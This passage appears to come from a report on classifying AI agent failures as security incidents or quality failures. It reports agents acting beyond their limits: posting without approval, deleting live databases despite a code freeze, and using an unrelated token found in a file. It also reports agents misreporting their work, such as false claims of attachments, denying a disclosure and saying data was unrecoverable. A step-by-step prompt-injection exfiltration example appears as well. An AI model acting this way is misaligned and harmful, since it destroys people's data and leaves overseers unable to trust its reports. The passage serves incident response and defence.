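A made-up balance can mislead the customer who reads it, but a correct balance also does harm if it reaches the wrong person. To classify a message from the billing agent, the company can ask whether the information is real and whether the recipient is entitled to it.

| | The recipient is entitled to it | The recipient is not entitled to it |
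|---|---|---|
| The information is real | Normal business, such as sending a customer her own statement | A disclosure, as in cases 2 and 5 |
| The agent invented it | False information, as in case 1 | False information about someone else, which discloses nothing if every detail is invented |

When an agent invents information, a recipient counts as "entitled" to it if they are entitled to the real information. A customer may know her own balance, so an email that gives her a made-up one is a quality failure and discloses no private information. A stranger who gets the same made-up figure learns nothing true about what the customer owes.

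Few messages are entirely invented, though. If the email to the stranger names the customer, the stranger learns that she has an account, even if the balance is wrong. A message that mixes real and invented details therefore discloses the real ones. When the company warns the customer, it should tell her which details are real and which are invented, because she needs to know both that a stranger has her address and that the debt in the email doesn't exist.

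An invented figure can also be right by luck. Many customers owe nothing, so an agent that makes up a balance of zero will often be correct. If it emails that balance to a stranger, the stranger has a true fact about another person's account from the one company that would know. This is better treated as a disclosure, even though the figure didn't come from the company's records, because confidentiality depends on who ends up with the information, not on how it got there. The company also shouldn't write to the stranger to explain which figures were real, since that would disclose more.

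Whether someone is entitled to receive information depends on the information as well as the person. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), privacy researchers judging contextual integrity also consider the sender, the person the information is about and the terms on which it is shared. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recruiter asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate, and the agent includes the candidate's background-check record. The manager should receive the update but not the record, so a filter that checks only the address would let the email through.

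In case 6, the agent gives an employee wrong advice about access settings. The advice alone is a quality failure, because it is false information sent to someone entitled to a correct answer. It becomes a security incident when the employee changes the settings and exposes real customer records to colleagues who aren't entitled to see them, even though the agent never sent a record to anyone. The case therefore fits the table only if the company classifies it by the exposed data rather than by the agent's advice.

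### How often agents disclose data with no attacker

Agents overshare fairly often in tests where nobody attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new staff or handling a refund. The files and databases mixed what the agent needed with things like passwords, health details and internal notes. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against a checklist. People who rechecked a sample agreed with more than 95% of its grades.

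Between 36.5% and 100% of runs met every applicable data-handling rule, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The failures included disclosures, but also cases where agents gathered more information than they needed.

Handling a customer's query correctly did little to stop agents from breaking data-handling rules. In one task, a customer asks about a late laptop delivery and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the models handled the delivery query correctly all 20 times, but also broke at least one data-handling rule each time. The third model broke none.

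That task also shows that a mistake can be hard to tell apart from manipulation. Baek and colleagues treat the pushy customer as an ordinary user, which is reasonable because customers do press for things they can't have. But a competitor posing as a customer could send the same messages, and the company might never find out which it had dealt with.

Some agents in the test guessed email addresses instead of looking them up. In an onboarding task, they put a staff member's name in front of the wrong domain at least eight times. If nobody owns the domain, the email bounces, but if another company owns it, that company may receive the email. Because the information is real and the recipient is unknown, an investigator needs the mail server's delivery records to tell whether the agent disclosed anything. An agent can also misstate what it sent. One told a new employee that it had attached the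 staff handbook when it had attached nothing, so an email that appears to enclose a customer's statement may not contain one.

In the flight-booking task, by contrast, the user was entitled to the information, but nothing the agent had seen supported it. The agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that its browser had never shown, then created two calendar entries for the trip.

Guo and colleagues found higher rates in a harsher test. They ran 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework (the software that connects the model to its tools) on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, chat and other applications. In a single run, the agents sent protected information to someone who shouldn't have it in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework had the highest.

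These figures don't predict what share of a company's own emails will contain information they shouldn't. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make oversharing likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. They also didn't give the agents the disclosure rules.

The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A billing agent that has never leaked a card number may still leak other details from a customer's file. The framework matters too, since Claude Opus 5 leaked data in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different framework, OpenClaw.

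Two more tests found frequent oversharing. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found that 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half of its scenarios, which targeted three kinds of failure, including sending content to an addressee who shouldn't have it. *CI-Work* (2026) tested models on business tasks and found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3, both now old models. None of the four tests measures how often agents leak data in everyday use, but their results make it hard to presume that an attacker caused a misdirected statement.

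### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In case 5, an outsider gets the agent to use its access for the outsider's benefit. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to misuse that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

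1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used it and saved them in the same directory. To make this possible, the staff gave it permission to write to files there.
3. The billing file was in that directory too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
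4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that directory. It could, so it wrote over the billing file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The system would have refused the user's own attempt to write to that file. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" because Tymshare gave it authority to save statistics, and whoever ran it gave it authority to write debugging output. The compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using.

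Hardy also points out that the code for writing the output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong later, when the staff granted the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that only reads and summarises email may be fairly safe until somebody gives it a tool for sending.

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references to files that also carry permission to use them. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

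Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant to destroy the bills, but the user's intent doesn't change how the loss happened or how to prevent it. However, a program that misuses its access isn't always a confused deputy. In case 2, the agent picks the wrong customer without anyone steering it, so it has made a mistake.

### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

The events in case 5 might go like this:

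1. An employee asks the billing agent to deal with the morning's email. The agent's credentials let it look up any customer and write to any address.
2. The agent's software fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's context, alongside the company's instructions and the employee's request.
3. One message comes from an outsider and includes an instruction to forward customer statements to a certain address.
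4. The model follows the instruction and requests the statements. The database accepts the agent's credential and returns them, so private data and the outsider's text are now in the same context.
5. The model requests an email to the outsider with the statements attached. The mail server accepts the credential and sends it.

The database and the mail server both made the checks that the company had set up. Neither check covers whose idea the request was.

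The theft requires three things in the same context: private data, text from someone the company doesn't trust, and a way to send data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but email isn't the only way to send data. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, private information also ended up in shared documents and calendars. An accidental disclosure requires only private data and a way to send it. A company that stops its agent from reading outsiders' messages therefore makes the theft in case 5 much less likely, but does nothing to prevent the accidental disclosure in case 2.

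In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". He contrasts it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the company or from a stranger.

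Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. David C thinks these measures reduce the risk but may never remove it, so, like Embrace The Red, he wants to limit what the agent can do. He advises designers to ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

He also recommends a rule from a discussion between two developers. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. This is similar to Hardy's capabilities. Under this rule, a billing agent reading a customer's email could look up only her account, and an email from a stranger would give it access to no accounts. The rule would stop the theft in case 5 and prevent some accidents. It helps less when an employee makes the request, because the agent then has the employee's access and can still confuse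 two customers.

### EchoLeak, a critical flaw with no known victim

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had the same three ingredients. Copilot read incoming email, could reach the user's files, and had a way for data to get out. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities.

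An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context. Aim Labs' own research page, *EchoLeak*, lists the whole chat history, material Copilot had fetched from the organisation's Microsoft data, and details such as user names. Cybersecurity Dive adds OneDrive documents, SharePoint content and Teams conversations. The default settings left most organisations that used Copilot at risk.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and NIST's vulnerability database scored it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, gives the reasoning behind both scores. Microsoft and NIST both rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high and assumed that an attacker would need no account and no action by the user. Microsoft gave the higher score because it also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and include a slight loss of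 integrity.

These scores measure what an attacker could have done. Microsoft said it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the flaw as "none". EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability, but it is not known to have caused an incident for any customer.

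That doesn't quite prove that nobody used it. Gruss told Goldman that the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions came from, so a victim might not have noticed. Microsoft was probably the only party with enough records to check across all its customers, and outsiders have to rely on its word.

Gruss blamed a design in which agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Fixing one flaw doesn't change that design. A year later, attackers could have used the SearchLeak flaw to steal emails and authentication codes through crafted links, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

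### Meta's "Sev 1" incident

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure with no attacker involved. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, first reported the incident. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and staff could then access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

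The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company also said the data had not leaked outside Meta and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. These statements suggest that the harm was limited, but they don't settle whether any unauthorised employee looked at the data, since a person could open a file and do nothing with it. Confidentiality was in jeopardy for about two hours, and it was lost if anyone looked.

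The spokesperson also played down the agent's part, telling The Verge that the "agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). The spokesperson argued that a human could have given the same bad advice, that the post carried a notice that it came from a bot, and that the engineer who followed the advice could have avoided the problem by checking further.

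This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't affect whether the event was a security incident. If a colleague's bad advice had opened the same data, Meta would still have had to close the access and find out who had used it. The point matters more for prevention. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Narrower credentials for the agent would not have helped unless they had stopped it from posting, but requiring a second person to approve access changes might have.

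The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1471* (2026), and the OECD's catalogue lists it as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Both public catalogues cover many kinds of AI harm, so Meta's own rating is better evidence of how security teams classify such an event.

| | EchoLeak | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on data | None documented, but an attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context | Staff could reach sensitive data without authorisation for about two hours |
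| Attacker | None known | None |
| Permission | An attack would have used the victim's access on behalf of an outsider | The agent posted without approval, and staff gained access they should not have had |
| Label | Vulnerability | Security incident |

Under the attacker view, the exposure at Meta would go to the people who maintain the agent, even though Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its scale. Under the effect view, the exposure is a security incident, at least if putting data at risk is enough.

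The authority view reaches the same answer, but only when it considers what the staff could see. The only limit the agent itself is known to have broken was about posting to a forum. It would still have broken that limit if its advice had been correct, and few people would then have called the post a security incident.

### What manipulation changes

In cases 2 and 5, a stranger ends up with a customer's statement, so the disclosure is the same with or without manipulation. The company has to find out which statements went out and who received them.

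The cases differ in what the recipient is likely to do next. In case 2, the recipient is another customer, who will probably delete the statement if the company asks. In case 5, the recipient went to some trouble to get the statements and presumably plans to use them. This greater risk may affect whom the company must notify. How the recipient got the data is only a rough guide to the risk, though, because an accidental recipient could be someone with a motive to misuse it, such as the customer's former husband.

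Containment also differs. Fixing the lookup does not help in case 5, because the planted email is still in the mailbox and the agent may read it again. The company has to keep a copy as evidence and then remove the email from everything an agent reads, including any notes or saved memory an agent has copied it into.

The company should look for other victims whether the cause was a mistake or an attack, but the search differs. If the agent confused two customers with the same surname, an investigator can check other customers who share a surname. After an attack, the investigator would search outgoing mail for the outsider's address, and search every mailbox and document that an agent reads for similar instructions. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal earlier attempts.

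At the start, an investigator may know only that a statement went to the wrong address. The agent's own account of what happened isn't reliable. In the refund task that Baek and colleagues ran, an agent reasoned that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it had not.

Rerunning the request is also weak evidence. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run. An agent can leak by accident on one attempt and not on the next, so a clean rerun doesn't point to an attacker. If nothing the agent had read contains an instruction to send the statement, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

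Case 6 could also involve manipulation. An outsider could plant false advice in a document that the agent consults, and the agent could repeat it to the employee, who then opens access to the customer records. The employee would be the confused deputy, a person with legitimate authority who has been tricked into misusing it. The company would close the access as it would after an honest mistake, but it would also have to find out whether the outsider could have reached the records while they were open.

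## Records deleted by an agent

When the billing agent deletes payment records (case 4), the harm is easy to see because the company's own staff look for the records and find nothing. After a misdirected email, the company may never learn whether the stranger opened it. The three views conflict more openly over deletions than over any other case. On the attacker view, most deletions are quality failures because they involve no attacker. On the effect view, they are security incidents because people have lost data they were entitled to use. On the authority view, the answer depends on whether the agent's limits are set by its credential, which usually allowed the deletion, or by what people wanted it to do.

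### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and eventually wiped the live database, which held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

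Those written instructions were the only restriction on the agent. Replit used a single database for development and live data, so an agent working on the app had direct access to the real records. SaaStr admits it had not realised this, and says nobody could have enforced a code freeze on the platform.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but Replit had a rollback feature, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The false answer was a hallucination much like the made-up balance in case 1. By itself it would have been a quality failure, but here it nearly made the data loss permanent.

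Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. SaaStr calls the event a "database deletion incident" and Replit's changes a "security overhaul". The Stack pointed out that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts, that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature, and that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project. That is a reasonable argument about severity, since few people may have needed the database that week, but the agent still deleted data that its owner had told it to leave alone.

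### The token at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. The founder, Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token (a string that software uses like a password), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

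Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He says he had no idea it could delete a volume, and that every Railway token has the same power. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine. It describes the token as "account scoped", the broadest kind available, and says that narrower kinds existed. Both accounts probably describe the same token, though Crane refers to its purpose and Railway to what it could access. They disagree over whether PocketOS had a safer option, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

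Deleting the database volume also deleted its backups. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but more frequent backups would have been deleted too. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

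Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Crane also says the data is restored, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its programming interface, as it already did for its dashboard, so that customers can undo them.

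Crane calls the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Railway says its system received a valid token and carried out the request, as it would have for any script. Neither describes it as an intrusion, but any security team would have called it an attack if an outsider had taken a token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a company's database.

### A second copy with 614 links in it

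The deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026 began with a task that did require deleting something. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project on a Windows computer. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a Russian news report, gives the fullest explanation of what happened:

1. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy.
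2. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary Windows folders but lead somewhere else on the disk.
3. The script left the junctions alone but followed them and deleted what it found on the other side, which was the live project.
4. After 103 seconds the script's log listed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

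The agent had unrestricted access to the developer's files. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that the built-in version does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version-control tool, keeps a project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, nobody could recover the history. The account of the incident relies on the developer's own Reddit post, which was no longer online when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it, and nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

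The script's mistake with folder links was a bug, and programmers were making the same mistake long before agents existed. But "bug" describes the cause, and on the effect view, a bug that destroys somebody's live files can also be a security incident.

### Kiro and "user error"

Amazon and the press disagree about an incident that interrupted a service, though no records were reported lost. Early in 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system the previous December. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and for 13 hours customers could not use a tool for tracking their cloud costs.

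Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, without giving a length, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. GeekWire also describes a dispute over a second event, which the Financial Times attributed to an AI tool. Amazon first called the claim that this second event had affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false", then said it had happened elsewhere in the company.

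The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the paper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. They also said that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, though they normally would. After the event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

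Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But the role's broad permissions explain only how the agent could delete it, not why it did so when it was supposed to fix a problem. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product.

Calling a deletion "user error" assigns blame but doesn't determine whether it was a security incident. Verizon counts misconfiguration among the errors that cause breaches. If a role gives an engineer more access than the company expected, a security control has failed. The label would also fit the other three events. Lemkin did not know that his development and live databases were the same, Crane left a very powerful token in a file, and the developer with the mirror had no current copy elsewhere. All three could have prevented or limited the damage, so the label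 does little to distinguish one deletion from another.

### What separates the four

More useful criteria are whether the deletion was part of the task, how long the people entitled to the data went without it, and whether anyone could restore it.

| Event | Was the deletion part of the task? | How long was access lost? | Was there a working backup? | Was the loss permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
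| Replit | No, the user had banned all changes | Until Lemkin restored the data | Yes, though the agent denied it | No |
| PocketOS | No | More than 30 hours for the most recent data | Yes, but the customer could not see it | Apparently not |
| 48,000 files | Only for the old mirror | Indefinitely | No current one | Yes, at least for the Git history |
| Kiro | Engineers allowed changes, but perhaps not this one | 13 hours | No report that anyone needed one | None reported |

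All four cases are security incidents on the effect view, but none are on the attacker view. Judged by effect, the loss of files was probably the most serious for the person affected, and the Kiro case the least serious relative to the size of the company.

When an agent deletes records, somebody with security training has to rule out a stolen token and check what else the token might have touched. At PocketOS, the host's log would have recorded a valid token deleting a database that the owner wanted to keep, and a theft of the token would look the same. Once everybody knows that no attacker was involved, supporters of the attacker view can point out that engineers already have good ways of handling outages. A reliability team would probably be better than a security team at rebuilding a deleted environment. Amazon reviews its failures, whatever their effect on customers, through what it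 calls a Correction of Error process, which led to the new safeguards after the Kiro event.

The authority view distinguishes between the events better than the other two. Replit's agent stayed within its database access but broke the user's instruction. The agent with the mirror had permission to delete the old copy and went beyond that permission. At PocketOS, Railway's server accepted the token, but Crane had issued it for managing domains and had never given it to the agent. The agent was using someone else's credentials, so it makes little sense to say that it stayed within its own. Under the attacker view, if anything that circumvents a security control counts as an attacker, this agent might count too, even though it was trying to fix a mismatch.

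Kiro is the hardest of the four to classify on the authority view, because the engineers let it make changes and its role allowed them. But Amazon said the permissions were "broader than expected". If so, the company had not meant the engineer's role to allow the deletion, which therefore went beyond what the organisation permits. If Amazon had deliberately given the role that power and let the agent use it without review, the outage would look more like the result of a poor decision. On the effect view, it would still be a security incident, as long as the company had not planned for customers to lose the service.

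### Deletions that somebody asked for

A person can ask for a deletion and regret it. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree (a separate working folder for one branch of a project). The agent suggested a wider clean-up, and he approved it without much thought. Thirty seconds later, all 29 of his active worktrees were gone, along with every change he had not committed to Git.

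In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says he asked OpenAI's Codex agent to delete unnecessary files in a project folder, and that it went on to delete 700 GB from the whole drive. His account is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, the agent deleted far more than he requested.

An approval should cover only what the person could reasonably see they were approving. If an employee looks at a list of 29 folders, knows that they contain unsaved work and agrees to delete them, the loss is an unwise decision and not a security incident, much as VERIS excludes deliberate choices from its error category. Gaubert's approval was weaker because he did not intend to lose his unsaved work. The loss is still unplanned on the effect view, but it is a borderline case on the authority view. A company would learn more from it by asking what the agent showed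 him before he said yes.

None of this excuses the deletion at PocketOS, where nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. An unrequested deletion is also more worrying because of what the agent might do next. After a bad request, a company can train its staff or add a confirmation screen, but an agent that deletes data to solve an unrelated problem may do so during any task.

### Test copies and live data

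In the September case, the same script deleted a spare copy and a live project within two minutes. Without the junctions, it would have removed only 7,332 old files that the agent was going to replace, and nobody would have heard about it. Losing a test copy is normally a quality failure at most, because everyone entitled to the data can still reach the original and the team can make another copy.

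But data labelled as a test copy can still matter. A test environment can hold the only version of unfinished work, as Gaubert's folders did, or share storage with the live system. Lemkin thought he had a separate development database when he did not. Cursor's agent later told Crane that it had guessed the volume belonged only to the staging environment. That explanation may be wrong, but the mistake it describes is plausible. An investigator should therefore find out what depended on the deleted data before accepting that it was only a test copy.

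### If everything comes back

According to the EDPB, even a temporary loss of access to personal data, like the hospital's, can be a breach, so a company may have had an incident even if it restores every record. The loss counts as permanent if the organisation cannot restore access, for example from a backup.

A working backup lowers the severity of a breach and may remove the organisation's duty to notify anyone, but the event is still a breach. In one of the board's examples, ransomware encrypts a company's data. If the company has a backup, restores the data in good time and finds that nobody took a copy, it does not need to tell the regulator or the people affected. The same reasoning should apply when an agent deletes data by mistake.

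Whether data is restored in "good time" depends on when people need it. PocketOS lost its bookings on a Friday afternoon, just before its customers' Saturday collections, so even a complete restore on Sunday came too late for some of them. The same 30-hour delay might have done little harm if the data had been an archive that staff open once a year.

If the label depended on whether the records were recovered, it would also come too late to be useful. Crane wrote his account believing that three months of data were gone, and Railway could not yet tell him otherwise. Lemkin's agent had told him that recovery was impossible. Both had to decide whom to call before they knew whether they would get their data back.

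A company also can't assume that a recovery will work because the last one did. After the PocketOS case, another Railway customer asked for the same help in a forum thread called *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone had accidentally dropped a schema, a group of tables, from a live database. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios". The agent at PocketOS had deleted a whole volume, and Railway kept a snapshot for that situation. In the second case, only the tables inside the volume had been deleted.

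The claim is more persuasive when someone reverses the deletion before anybody tries to use the data. If a database keeps deleted records readable for 48 hours and an engineer cancels the deletion in the first minute, nobody has lost access. Under NIS2 that is a near miss, though it is still worth finding out why the agent tried to delete the records.

Restoring data can also destroy the record of what happened. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards later database changes and the "AI conversation context". A company should therefore copy the conversation before rolling back.

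### The deleted payment records

Suppose that in case 4 an employee asks the billing agent to remove duplicate payment records, and it also deletes a month of genuine ones. An engineer restores the previous night's backup six hours later. During those six hours the staff cannot tell who has paid, so this is a security incident on the effect view. It is also one on the authority view, at the task and policy layers.

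The deletion harms integrity as well as availability. Without the record of her payment, a customer who paid €120 appears to owe €120. The missing month is easy to notice, unlike a few figures that an agent has silently overwritten. But if the agent emails reminders at noon, it asks customers for money they have already paid, and restoring the records does not undo those emails.

Payments that arrived that morning are not in the backup either. The company can get the amounts and dates from its bank, much as the rental firms rebuilt their bookings from payment histories, but the bank's records may not show which bill each payment was for. If nobody can work that out, part of the loss is permanent even though the restore succeeded.

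If no reminders went out and the staff rebuilt the morning's entries the same day, this would be a minor incident. The company would have to document it under the GDPR, because payment records are personal data, but probably would not have to notify the regulator. The incident would be much more serious if there were no usable backup, or if the company had cut off customers who appeared not to have paid. If the agent had deleted only the duplicates, or a test copy that the team could rebuild, there would be no security incident.

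## How to classify a case in practice

When an agent deletes a company's payment records, the company has to respond before anyone settles which of the three views is right, so the procedure below draws on all three. No organisation has published it in this form or tested it.

1. Stop the agent from doing more harm, and copy the evidence before resetting anything.
2. Rebuild what happened from the logs, not from the agent's account of itself.
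3. Ask whether real information reached someone not entitled to it, whether a stored record changed wrongly, and whether people lost access to data or a service they were entitled to. If any answer is yes and the company had not planned that outcome, the event is a security incident.
4. Check whether the agent went beyond its credentials, its task or the company's policy. If it broke a rule about who may see, change or destroy data, the event is a security incident even if no harm followed.
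5. Look for outside influence, and take precautions against an attacker until a search has excluded one. If an outsider steered the agent, the event is a security incident whatever the output was.
6. Set the severity, and decide whom to notify, separately from the label.
7. Send everything else to the quality team, with a way back if the error recurs or someone could exploit it.

Step 3 applies the effect view's test, which decides most cases because a company can usually apply it before it knows the cause. Step 4 covers an agent that opens an off-limits folder and does nothing with the contents. Step 5 covers the case the effect view handles worst, in which a planted instruction makes the agent email a false balance. No record has changed, but an outsider is steering an agent that can also read accounts and delete payments, which is an imminent threat to the data.

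### Stopping the agent

Brennen, of the US investment firm In-Q-Tel, says it can take weeks to work out why an AI system went wrong. Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system while the cause is investigated. Microsoft likewise tells responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel.

This conflicts with the Coalition for Secure AI's advice to make forensic copies before containment, but only for some measures. Switching off a tool or revoking a credential destroys very little evidence, so the company can do it at once. Resetting the agent's memory, deleting a suspicious email or rolling back a database can destroy evidence, so the company should make a copy first.

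Deciding how much to switch off is harder. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), recommends isolating the smallest faulty part, such as one outside service, so that the rest can keep working. It warns that organisations that can control a system but not observe it tend to shut down too much.

For the billing agent, the first restriction should probably be broader than that, because at three in the morning nobody knows whether the fault lies in the address lookup, the model or an incoming email. The company can disable sending, writing and deleting together, leave the agent able to look up accounts, and restore each tool as engineers rule it out as the cause.

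### What to keep

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The system prompt and the user's request | What the agent's task was |
| Emails, documents, search results and saved memory that the agent read | Whether an outsider planted an instruction |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agent did, and whether it looked up a figure or made it up |
| The account and credential behind each call | Whether the agent used access that nobody had given it |
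| Recipients, with the mail server's delivery records | Who received what |
| The agent's raw output, and copies of records before and after each change | Which statements and entries are false |
| Versions of the model, its settings and its tools | What changed before the first error |

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends logging a timestamp and a session identifier, so that investigators can put events from several systems in order. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds that logs should include changes to the agent's environment, such as wider permissions, newly enabled connectors and replaced keys.

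These logs create a privacy problem, because a full record of the billing agent's work contains every statement it sent. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and anonymise what users type by default, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises companies to settle the trade-off between privacy and investigation before an incident. Wu's longest silent failure lasted 60 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of how it began.

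An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is at most a lead. A model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so it can make them up, as Replit's agent did when it said that nobody could recover the data. Microsoft (2026) recommends using system records to reconstruct which data an agent reached and whether it used its authorisation as expected. Automated warnings also need caution. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook for investigators treats a flag for a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions) as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack.

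### Why a rerun may show nothing

Engineers will want to run the same prompt again, but this may not reproduce the wrong output. A language model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so identical input can lead to a different tool call. The input is also rarely identical. By the next morning somebody may have deleted the email or restored the ledger, and the agent's saved memory may have changed. The model itself may have been updated too. The AI Safety Institute adds that AI systems depend on outside data and services, which change while the system is running.

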